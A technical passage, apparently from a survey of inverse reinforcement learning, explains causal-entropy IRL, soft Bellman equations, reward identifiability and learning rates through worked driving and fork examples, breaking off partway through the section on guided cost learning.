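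In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the example into a diagnostic test for learning algorithms. Each episode lasts five steps and the goal gives a reward of 1 for every step spent there, so arriving a step early adds 1 to the reward, against a penalty of 0.69. They ran each algorithm 15 times. Trained on demonstrations from an optimal expert, the 2008 method performed poorly and causal-entropy IRL performed well. The other methods tested, including behavioural cloning, avoided the problem because they process state-action pairs one at a time.

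### Where the optimism comes from

The error is easiest to find in the backward pass. Write $V(s) = \log z(s)$ for the logarithm of the number that the backward pass computes for each state, and $Q(s,a)$ for the same quantity after the demonstrator has committed to action $a$. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that with random outcomes the 2008 scoring leads to

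$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp V(s')\big]$$

where the average is over the possible next states $s'$. Exponentiating before averaging lets the best outcome dominate. For the shortcut, the result is $\log(0.5e + 0.5e^{-100}) = 0.307$, while the average value of its outcomes is −49.5.

A disaster with probability $p$ can therefore lower an action's value by at most $-\log(1-p)$ relative to an action that always has the good outcome. For a one-in-a-thousand disaster, the limit is about 0.001, however much reward the disaster destroys.

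Levine explains this as an assumption that the demonstrator controls the environment as well as their own actions, and pays a penalty for pushing outcomes away from their true probabilities. In the risky path, the model's chance of reaching the bad state after taking the shortcut is about $10^{-44}$ instead of one half. The remedy is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and find the policy whose trajectories come closest to the 2008 distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The transition probabilities then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. This leaves the problem

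$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second measures how unpredictable the actions are to someone who sees each state as it arrives.

### Causal entropy

This second term is the *causal entropy*. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey took it from the theory of communication channels with feedback, and defined it as

$$H(A\,\|\,S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log P(a_t\mid s_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})\Big]$$

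Causal entropy conditions each action only on the states and actions up to that moment, whereas ordinary conditional entropy conditions it on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of the whole trajectory into causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising this sum therefore rewards actions merely for having uncertain outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls the transition term "bonus entropy".

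In the risky path, let $q$ be the probability of taking the shortcut. Trajectory entropy is highest at $q = 2/3$, where the three trajectories are equally likely. Causal entropy is highest at $q = 1/2$. Conditional entropy is zero for every $q$, because the next state reveals which action came before it. The transition probabilities in the 2008 formula remove the bonus. When every reward is zero, the formula gives the shortcut probability $1/2$, so its failure comes from how it values lucky outcomes. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) describes the general difficulty with maximising entropy over paths. The solution may not split into the true transition probabilities and a policy, and then no demonstrator could produce it.

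### The soft Bellman equations

Causal-entropy IRL finds the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose expected feature counts match the demonstrations. As in the deterministic derivation, the multipliers $\theta$ on the feature counts act as reward weights. For fixed weights, the policy maximises expected reward plus causal entropy and is computed backward from the last step.

In state $s$ at the last step, set $Q(s,a) = r(s,a)$ and define $V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. The numbers $\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$ then sum to 1 over the actions, so they form a policy, which we can call $\pi^*$. The quantity to maximise is

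$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[Q(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)\big] = V(s) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and the best achievable value is $V(s)$. One step earlier, an action earns its immediate reward and then leads to a state worth $V(s')$, so the same argument applies with the expected value of $V(s')$ added to $Q$. Repeating this for every step gives the *soft Bellman equations*:

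$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)$$

These equations have the same form as the ordinary Bellman equations, but with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials in place of the maximum over actions. That logarithm is close to the maximum when one action is much better than the rest, which is why computing the values this way is called *soft value iteration*. With discounting, $\gamma$ multiplies the expected value of the next state.

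For the risky path, the sure route has $Q = 1$ and the shortcut has $Q = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -49.5$. The value of the starting state is $\log(e^{1} + e^{-49.5})$, which is 1 to more than twenty decimal places. The shortcut's probability is $e^{-49.5-1} = e^{-50.5}$, or about $10^{-22}$. If the bad state were worth −200, the probability would fall to $e^{-100.5}$, so the probability now reflects the full severity of the bad outcome.

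A soft-optimal policy still gives every action some probability. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) writes this policy as $\pi = \exp((Q-V)/\lambda)$, where raising the temperature $\lambda$ makes the choices more even and lowering it toward zero gives the ordinary optimal policy. Economists derive almost the same model, called dynamic discrete choice, from different assumptions. They assume that people maximise reward exactly, but that each option carries a random bonus or penalty that the person sees and the analyst does not. If these shocks follow an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities take the same form, and Rawat and Rust describe the two models as nearly isomorphic.

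### Learning the weights

The learner adjusts the weights in the same loop as the 2008 method, except that soft value iteration replaces the old backward pass. The forward pass then computes the expected feature counts from the resulting policy and the true transition probabilities.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved a guarantee that the earlier treatment of randomness lacks. The causal-entropy policy minimises the worst-case log-loss of its predictions over all possible demonstrator policies with the right feature counts. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what the demonstrator actually did.

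They also tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances, using five imperfect hovering demonstrations of 100 steps each. Under the true cost, the controller learned with causal entropy did better than the demonstrations. The one learned with maximum-margin planning did poorly because no optimal controller for any cost matched the imperfect flights. The comparison did not include the 2008 formula, so it is better evidence about coping with imperfect demonstrators than with random outcomes.

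Random outcomes can distort the learned weights even when no disaster is possible. Suppose the 2 km route in the three-route example crosses a drawbridge. The bridge is up on one trip in ten, and the driver then has to turn back and drives 6 km in all, so the route's expected length is 2.4 km. A soft-optimal driver with a weight of −1 per kilometre takes the three routes with probabilities 0.571, 0.313 and 0.115, and averages 2.773 km.

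Given a long record of this driver, causal-entropy IRL recovers the weight of −1, while fitting the 2008 formula exactly gives −0.45. At a weight of −1, that formula implies that drivers who choose the bridge find it up on only 0.2% of trips, so the 10% in the record looks like evidence that the driver doesn't mind extra kilometres. The algorithm printed in 2008 gives −0.82. This is closer to the true weight because the algorithm's forward pass uses the true transition probabilities, the inconsistency that Snoswell and colleagues identified.

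### Cloning with a restriction

Under the causal model, the log-probability of a trajectory is

$$\log p(\tau\mid\theta) = \sum_t \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) + \log I(s_0) + \sum_t \log\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Only the first sum depends on the weights, so maximising the demonstrations' likelihood means minimising the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the recorded actions. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that minimising this loss over a class of policies is behavioural cloning. Causal-entropy IRL is behavioural cloning restricted to policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the chosen family. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) formulates the problem in two levels, where an outer search over rewards maximises the log-likelihood of the actions and an inner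 search finds the soft-optimal policy.

If the reward can be any function of the state and action, the restriction disappears. Any cloned policy $\hat\pi$ that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for the reward $r(s,a) = \log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$. At the last step, the exponentiated rewards sum to 1 over actions, so $V = 0$. The step before therefore also has $Q = \log\hat\pi$, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this correspondence between policies and rewards is one-to-one.

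So any advantage over cloning has to come from limiting the reward. On the original ten trips, the distance-only reward fits very slightly worse than cloning, with an average log-loss of 0.901 compared with 0.898, but it can also be used to predict trips on other maps.

Likelihood and feature matching remain two views of one problem, as they were in 2008, but now with a condition. Substituting $\log\pi = Q - V$ turns the log-likelihood of the actions into

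$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big] - V(s_t)\Big)$$

If outcome frequencies in the demonstrations match the true probabilities, the expected value of the next state equals, on average, the value of the state that followed. Substituting one for the other makes neighbouring terms cancel, leaving the average demonstrated reward minus $V(s_0)$. The derivative of $V(s_0)$ with respect to the weights is the policy's expected feature counts, so the gradient is again the demonstrated counts minus the expected counts.

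In a short record, the outcomes won't match their probabilities exactly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tracks the difference with a term for each step: the value of the state that occurred minus the value expected beforehand. Suppose the driver takes the three routes 114, 63 and 23 times over 200 trips. About 11 raised bridges would be expected, but the driver meets 15. Matching the kilometres actually driven gives a weight of −0.75. Minimising the log-loss of the choices still gives −1, because the driver chose the same routes as before. Feature matching also gives −1 if the learner counts every bridge trip as 2.4 km, whether or not the bridge was raised. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey likewise suggest taking both averages with respect to the known transition probabilities.

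### When the simpler formula is safe

When each action can lead to only one next state, $\log\mathbb{E}[\exp V(s')]$ and $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ both equal $V(s')$, so the two backward passes are identical. In the original three-route network, for example, the first junction has $V = \log 0.203 = -1.592$ and the direct road has $Q = -2$, so its probability is $\exp(-2 + 1.592) = 0.665$, the same as before. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also states that the 2008 and 2010 methods are identical in deterministic environments. The correction therefore makes no difference to a road-map model like the one for Pittsburgh.

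Several later methods still depend on the deterministic formula. According to Gleave and Toyer, guided cost learning, an early method for neural rewards, is well founded only when outcomes are certain, and many key results for its successor, adversarial IRL, need the same assumption. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus entropy, but gives the trajectory probability in the 2008 form, with transition probabilities and a single partition function. Gammelli and colleagues warn in their textbook that the plain exponential formula holds only in deterministic environments.

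The 2008 formula can also be exact in a random environment if all the possible outcomes of each action have the same value. Cao and colleagues describe a stronger condition, noting that the formula corresponds to a value function that is constant across states. The demonstrator would then weigh only immediate rewards.

If an action's possible outcomes differ only a little in value, the formula overstates the action's value by about half the variance of $V(s')$. With a weight of −1, if a raised drawbridge added only half a kilometre to the trip, the error would be 0.01, too small to matter for most purposes. The error is 0.30 with the 4 km detour and almost 50 for the risky path, so a method that uses the 2008 formula works well only when outcomes are nearly certain, or at least nearly equal in value.

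## How much of the reward can be recovered

Causal-entropy IRL handles random outcomes correctly, but even a correct model of the demonstrator does not determine a unique reward. To separate this problem from noise and modelling errors, suppose that the demonstrator is exactly soft-optimal and that the learner knows the discount factor $\gamma$ and the temperature $\lambda$ and has unlimited demonstrations. The learner can then recover the policy $\pi$ and the transition probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues determined which rewards are consistent with this information.

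### One free number for each state

Take any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

makes $\pi$ the soft-optimal policy, and that every reward compatible with $\pi$ has this form.

Putting the reward into the soft Bellman equations shows why it works. Adding the discounted value of the next state to the reward gives $Q(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s)$. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so $\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$ equals $v(s)$, and the policy $\exp((Q-v)/\lambda)$ is $\pi$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the equations have no other solution. Conversely, if some reward produces $\pi$, rearranging the same equations puts that reward in this form, with $v$ equal to its value function.

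With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The $n$ missing numbers are the values $v(s)$, and more data from the same environment will not determine them.

Setting $v = 0$ everywhere leaves $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the reward built from a cloned policy's log-probabilities in the previous section. Its numbers can look very different from the true ones. In the three-route network, where the two longer routes share their first kilometre, a driver with a reward of −1 per kilometre produces these numbers:

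| Road | True reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| First junction to destination, 2 km | −2 | −0.408 |
| First junction to second junction, 1 km | −1 | −1.094 |
| Second junction to destination, 2 km | −2 | −0.313 |
| Second junction to destination, 3 km | −3 | −1.313 |

The three complete routes have total rewards of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each total is 1.59 above the route's true reward, so the routes' probabilities are unchanged, even though the shortest road now appears to have the second-lowest reward.

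This is an example of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. They added $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. The agent gains $\Phi$ on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so the added terms cancel along a trajectory except the one for the starting state, which no action can change. Choosing $\Phi = -v$ gives the two extra terms in the formula above.

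Some uses of a reward are unaffected by this freedom. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all compatible rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies starting from the same state, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. The log-probabilities of a clone are therefore enough to rank policies in the original environment.

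### When the environment changes

Suppose a demonstrator with $\lambda = 1$ goes left at a fork 90% of the time. Left leads to place A and right to place B, the trip ends at either place, and there is no discounting. The odds are 9 to 1, so going left must be worth $\ln 9 = 2.197$ more than going right. The extra 2.197 could be a reward for turning left or a reward for being in A. Both rewards predict the same behaviour at this fork.

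The two rewards fit the original data equally well, but they favor opposite actions if the roads are swapped so that left leads to B and right leads to A. A demonstrator rewarded for turning left will still go left 90% of the time, while one rewarded for reaching A will go right 90% of the time.

The same thing can happen to the three-route driver. Suppose the town extends the 1 km road so that it runs straight to the destination and is still 1 km long. The driver now takes it on 73% of trips, but the log-probability reward predicts 33%. An agent that maximised that reward would always take the 2 km road. The prediction is off because the reward of −1.094 for the 1 km road includes the value of continuing from the second junction, and the road no longer goes there.

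Shaping does harm here even though Ng, Harada and Russell's result holds in every environment. Their bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it changes when the roads change. A reward that depends only on the current state and action contains the average bonus for the old destinations, and it keeps that average after the roads have changed.

### Watching the demonstrator under different conditions

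Observing the same demonstrator at the swapped fork would settle which reward is right. Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. Each policy gives an expression for the reward, and the two must be equal for every state and action:

$$\lambda\log\pi_1 + v_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] = \lambda\log\pi_2 + v_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')]$$

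This gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere. The constant doesn't affect the policy in this setting because the task never ends.

Cao and colleagues' definition of "enough" is hard to check, because it refers to all possible value functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test. For each action $a$, write the transition probabilities in environment $i$ as an $n \times n$ matrix $T^i_a$. Then stack the following blocks, one for each action:

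$$\big(\,I-\gamma_1T^1_a \quad\; I-\gamma_2T^2_a\,\big)$$

The two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank $2n-1$. For two identical environments with the same discount factor, the rank is at most $n$.

To apply the test to the fork, suppose the choice repeats forever with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the first environment, left leads to A and right leads to B from either place. In the second, the directions are swapped. With two states and two actions, the matrix is 4 by 4. Its rank is 3, which equals $2\times2-1$, so observing both environments is enough.

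Two discount factors can have the same effect without any change to the environment. Suppose a second demonstrator at the original one-off fork counts a reward one step away at half its value. If the reward is for the turn, this person also goes left 90% of the time. If it is for the place, its value falls from 2.197 to 1.099, or $\ln 3$, and the person goes left only 75% of the time. Rolland and colleagues showed that different discount factors are sufficient only if the actions have enough influence on what comes next. For every non-constant function of the state, there must be at least one state where the function's expected next value depends on the action.

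Some rewards can't be recovered no matter how many demonstrators the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues proved this for environments with an *exogenous* variable, meaning one that no one's actions affect, such as the weather or a stock market. A driver may hate rain, but subtracting 5 from the reward of every rainy day changes no decision, because no decision affects the rain. This is harmless as long as the variable stays outside everyone's control. But suppose a learner infers a shopkeeper's reward from stock orders, treating customer demand as exogenous. A later planner who can advertise would need to know how much extra demand is worth, and can't find that out from the inferred reward.

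Even when the rank is high enough, the recovered reward is unreliable if the environments differ only slightly. Cao and colleagues note that stability depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how much they magnify small errors in the estimated policies. At the one-off fork, the learner finds the place's reward by dividing the difference in the two demonstrators' log-odds by the difference in their discount factors. With 1,000 recorded choices from each demonstrator and discount factors of 1 and 0.5, the standard error of the reward is about 0.26. With discount factors of 1 and 0.95, it is about 2.9, which is larger than the reward itself.

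The learner also has to know the demonstrators' discount factors, which people rarely report. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the learner assumes the wrong factors, either no reward fits or only one does, up to a constant, and that one may be false. Suppose the true reward is for being in A, and the learner assumes the second demonstrator's factor is 0.8 when it is 0.5. The only reward that fits then gives 5.49 for being in A and −3.30 for turning left, and it fits both demonstrators perfectly. A third demonstrator who ignores the future would expose the mistake, because they would go left half the time and the false reward predicts 3.6%. In the paper's experiments with more than two demonstrators, only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward, so extra demonstrators can also help identify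 the factors.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) had earlier studied a learner that chooses the environments in which the demonstrator acts. If the learner can choose any transition probabilities, it can recover everything about the reward that behaviour can reveal, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If it must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

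Amin and Singh assumed a reward that depends only on the state and a demonstrator who is exactly optimal. This demonstrator always goes left if left is worth more, whether by 0.1 or by 100. The learner can therefore recover the reward only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states count as the same. A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more, because how often it goes left depends on how much more left is worth. At temperature 1, going left 90% of the time means that left is worth 2.197 more, and going left 99% of the time means that it is worth 4.595 more. The learner has to know the temperature to calculate this, because a weight of −2 per kilometre at temperature 2 produces the same trip probabilities as a weight of −1 at temperature 1.

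### Restricting the reward

Often the learner can observe only one environment. It can then rule out some rewards in advance, most commonly by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. At the fork, this assumption excludes a reward for turning left itself, so A must be the better place.

Cao and colleagues showed exactly when one policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant, if outcomes are certain. Call two states linked if some third state offers a choice between moving to one and moving to the other. Chains of these links must connect all the states. With random outcomes, they also require enough actions with independent effects. The linking condition fails, for example, for a machine that always alternates between loading and unloading. Adding 1 to the reward of every loading state and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from that of every unloading state changes no decision, because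 each subtraction, once discounted, cancels the addition before it.

The assumption that reward depends only on the state may be false. Fuel use, effort and the annoyance of a left turn depend on the action. Sometimes we can detect the mistake from the data, because a state-only reward has to satisfy about $nk$ equations with only $n$ unknown values, so for many policies no such reward exists. But at the repeated fork, a demonstrator whose reward comes entirely from turning left behaves exactly like one who values A at 2.44 more than B. The learner would choose the state-only explanation and be wrong as soon as the roads were swapped. Some adversarial methods that aim to learn a transferable reward rely on the same assumption.

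A fixed deadline can also help if the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows what the final state is worth. At the last step, the demonstrator has no later choices to consider, so the learner can infer differences in immediate reward from what the demonstrator does. Earlier choices also depend on rewards over progressively longer futures. Cao and colleagues proved that this variation identifies the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator can reach every state at a common time and the possible action sequences divide time among the states in sufficiently different ways. If the reward may change from one step to the next, the ambiguity returns.

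MaxEnt IRL limited the reward to a few features from the start. In the three-route example, distance is the only feature, and unlimited data determine its weight exactly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, in general, two sets of weights produce the same trajectories if and only if they differ in a direction along which the fitting loss has no curvature. When outcomes are certain and $\lambda = 1$, the curvature is the variance of the feature counts under the model. For distance at a weight of −1, it is 0.42. A feature that every trip has exactly once, such as starting the engine, has zero variance, so any weight for it fits the data equally well.

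Features remove the ambiguity only by restricting which rewards the learner can fit. The shaped rewards in the earlier table fit the driver's policy as well as −1 per kilometre does, and they are excluded only because they are not multiples of distance.

### States the demonstrator never reaches

A soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, so over an endless record the demonstrator visits every state that can be reached from the starting point. Cao and colleagues point out that the learner gets no information about actions in the other states. The rewards of all $k$ actions in such a state are free, rather than the one number left free in a visited state, because the policy there is also unknown.

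If no road reaches a place, its learned reward makes no difference until someone builds one. Gradient ascent leaves that reward at its starting value, often zero, because the place appears neither in the demonstrations nor in the trips the model predicts. A planner that uses the reward on the new map would then treat the place as neutral, even if the demonstrator would have gone far out of their way to avoid it.

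Features help only if the new place resembles the old ones. For example, if the new connection is a ferry and no earlier route had one, we can't estimate the weight for ferries from the data.

A visited state can also have an undetermined reward. If the demonstrator starts in some state, leaves at once and can never return, adding the same amount to the reward of every action in that state does not change the likelihood of the demonstrations. So a reward that is correct everywhere else may be wrong by any amount in the starting state.

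A short record will also miss some reachable states, and maximum likelihood treats these differently. Suppose each of the three routes has its own weight and nobody in the record takes the 4 km route. Lowering that route's reward always makes the recorded trips more probable, so maximizing the likelihood pushes it toward minus infinity. The fit can't distinguish a terrible route from one that is only a little longer than the others.

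### Learning rates for likelihood-based methods

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses how quickly the learned weights approach their target as the number of demonstrations grows. Its main theorem concerns feature matching under the causal-entropy model, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood when outcomes are certain. It assumes:

- $n$ independent demonstrations of a task with a fixed number of steps
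- known transition probabilities and temperature
- a reward that is linear in $d$ bounded features
- some curvature in every direction, so that the data can determine every weight

The states and actions can be continuous, and the demonstrations do not have to cover all of them. If no weights reproduce the demonstrator exactly, the target $\theta_\star$ is the best-fitting set of weights.

Once $n$ is large enough, the estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

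$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_\star\|_H^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{d_\star\log(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{B^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\kappa\,n^2}$$

Here $B$ bounds the size of the feature counts, $\kappa$ is the smallest curvature in any direction, and $d_\star$ is an effective number of features. The squared error therefore falls as $1/n$. So does the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learned ones, minus the divergence that the best weights would give. Earlier guarantees for this kind of excess fell as $1/\sqrt n$, so cutting the bound to a tenth took a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many. The paper also proves that no method can improve on the $1/n$ rate for the weights when outcomes are certain and the model is correct.

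For the three-route driver, the standard error of the weight is 0.11 after 200 trips and would be 0.011 after 20,000. The subscript $H$ means that the theorem measures errors by their effect on behaviour, so a weight that hardly affects the driver's choices can be far off even when the bound is small. If the learner uses both distance and travel time, and their totals have a correlation of 0.99 across the routes drivers take, the variance of each weight is about 50 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated.

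$d_\star$ equals the actual number of features when outcomes are certain, the model is correct and $\lambda = 1$. Random outcomes can make it larger, because the features being matched depend on chance as well as on choices. In the drawbridge example, where a raised bridge on one trip in ten turned the 2 km route into 6 km, $d_\star$ is about 4.1 although distance is the only feature. After 200 trips, matching the kilometres actually driven gives a standard error of 0.27, while maximising the likelihood of the driver's choices gives 0.14.

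Likelihood fitting gives the more accurate estimate but is generally harder to compute when outcomes are random. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that feature matching is still a convex problem in such environments, but likelihood fitting generally is not, so a search for the best weights can get stuck before reaching them. It is still unknown whether any algorithm for these environments is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

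Foster and colleagues had obtained the same rate, $d/n$, for cloning policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features up to normalisation, so the $1/n$ rate does not make IRL more data-efficient than cloning. IRL has the advantage if the reward is simple and the policy it produces is complicated. For example, a single weight on distance can determine the turns at thousands of junctions. Cloning is the better choice if the policy is simple and no reward in the learner's family produces it.

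### Estimating the policy first, then the reward

Since the policy and $v$ together determine the reward, a learner can estimate the policy by ordinary cloning and choose $v$ afterwards. Two papers analyse this approach with different choices of $v$.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* estimates the policy by maximum likelihood with a penalty for complexity, then selects the compatible reward with the smallest average square over the situations the demonstrator encounters. That reward is unique, but it need not be the true one. At the repeated fork, it splits the reward between place and turn, giving 1.09 more for being in A than in B and 1.21 more for turning left than right. After the swap, it predicts that the demonstrator will go left 56% of the time, while the correct answer is 90% if the true reward depends on the turn and 10% if it depends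 on the place.

The paper's guarantees therefore concern how fast the estimate approaches this selected reward. They assume one long recording of $N$ steps instead of many separate trips, a known discount factor and temperature, a finite set of actions, and a minimum probability for every action. The demonstrator must also settle into a stable pattern of visits, and the mixing time $\tau$ measures how long the starting point continues to affect that pattern. If the true policy belongs to a family with $D$ parameters, the squared error falls roughly as $D\tau/N$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so slower mixing requires a longer recording to reach the same accuracy.

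If the learner assumes only that $Q$ varies smoothly with the state, the squared error falls more slowly, at a rate of about $N^{-2b/(2b+m)}$, where $m$ is the dimension of the state and $b$ is the smoothness of $Q$, roughly the number of derivatives it has. With $b = 2$, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about 3,200 times as much in ten. A lower bound shows that no estimator can do much better, even one that is given the shaping term.

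These rates also assume that the learner can do the second step exactly, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, the paper uses a second, independent recording and approximates the transitions with a set of basis functions. The guarantee then includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* instead asks the user to supply the missing information. In every state, the user fixes the average reward under some reference policy $\mu$ at a known value $g(s)$. Often $\mu$ always picks one *anchor action*, such as doing nothing, whose reward is assumed to be zero. One condition per state is exactly enough to determine the $n$ free numbers. The method, GenPQR, first trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions. Then it solves

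$$Q(s,a) = \log\hat\pi(a\mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big], \qquad a'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s')$$

by repeated regression. The reward of an action is its $Q$ minus the average $Q$ under $\mu$ in the same state, plus $g(s)$.

At the repeated fork, suppose the user declares that turning right has zero reward in both places. For turning right, $Q = \log 0.1/(1-0.9) = -23.03$. For turning left, $Q = \log 0.9 + 0.9\times(-23.03) = -20.83$. The difference is 2.197, so GenPQR assigns a reward of 2.197 to the left turn and zero to the place. This is correct if turning right has zero reward in both places. If the reward comes from being in A, the declaration is false, and more data will make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

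With a correct declaration, the error of the learned reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{C_1C_2}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{d_Q}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{d_\pi}{p\,n}}\right)$$

where $n$ is now the number of recorded steps, and $d_Q$ and $d_\pi$ measure the complexity of the models for $Q$ and the policy. The term $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains if the regression model can't represent the functions it has to fit. The theorem assumes that both steps generalise from the data at standard rates. The squared error then falls as $1/n$, apart from $\varepsilon$, which matches the rate for direct likelihood fitting.

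The constants can be large. $C_1$ is the greatest ratio between the reference policy's probability of an action and the demonstrator's, so $C_1$ is 100 if the demonstrator takes an anchor action 1% of the time. $C_2$ measures how well the recorded states and actions cover those the reference policy would lead to. $p$ is the smallest probability of any action, and if it falls from 10% to 0.1%, the last term grows tenfold.

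The paper tests GenPQR in a simulator where the anchor action's reward really is zero, and compares it with DeepPQR, an earlier anchor-action method. With 200 trajectories and an anchor action that makes up 16% of the steps, the mean squared error of the reward is 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and an anchor action that makes up 25% of the steps, the errors are closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. GenPQR does better mainly because it learns from every action, while an important step in DeepPQR uses only the anchor. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rises above 4, while GenPQR's stays below 0.5.

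Another experiment replaces the declared reward with measurements. Besides the demonstrations, the learner receives separate trajectories that record states and noisy rewards but not actions. These provide the average reward in each state, which is what the demonstrations lack. With 20 actions and 100 of the extra trajectories, GenPQR does about as well as with the anchor. With 5,000 extra trajectories, its error is 0.21, compared with 0.44 when it has a correct anchor and no reward measurements.

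## Neural rewards, from robots to language models

A weighted sum of features can express only what somebody thought to measure. For a robot pouring almonds from one cup into another, it is hard to say which measurements belong on the list. Researchers therefore replaced the sum with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a reward. The likelihood of the demonstrations is still the objective, and its gradient has the same two parts as before. If $r_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to trajectory $\tau$, then

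$$\nabla L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \nabla r_\theta(\tilde\tau_i) \;-\; \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,\nabla r_\theta(\tau)$$

For a linear reward, $\nabla r_\theta(\tau)$ is the feature counts, and the formula reduces to the 2008 one. But when the reward is a neural network, the objective is no longer concave, so two training runs can end with different rewards.

Markus Wulfmeier, Peter Ondruska and Ingmar Posner introduced *deep MaxEnt IRL* in 2015. They kept the exact backward and forward passes. The error signal for each state is the demonstrator's visit frequency minus the model's expected frequency, and it is backpropagated through the network. Suppose a network starts by giving every road in the three-route example a reward of zero, so each route has probability 1/3. The driver takes the direct road on 66.5% of trips, so the error signal for that road is +0.332. For the last roads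 of the 3 km and 4 km routes, it is −0.088 and −0.243. The parameter update then raises the first reward and lowers the other two. Gleave and Toyer credit the method with learning rewards from pixel images of grid worlds.

The exact passes require known transition probabilities and few enough states to sweep through. A robot arm has a continuum of states, and there is no exact model of how almonds fall. The first term of the gradient is still easy to compute, because it is an average over the recordings. The second term is an expectation over trajectories of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, and computing it exactly would require solving a reinforcement learning problem before every update.

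### Guided cost learning

Importance sampling avoids this by drawing trajectories from another distribution $q$ and weighting each one by $w(\tau) = \exp(r_\theta(\tau))/q(\tau)$ to correct for the difference. The average weight estimates the partition function $Z$, and the weighted average of $\nabla r_\theta(\tau)$ estimates the second term of the gradient.

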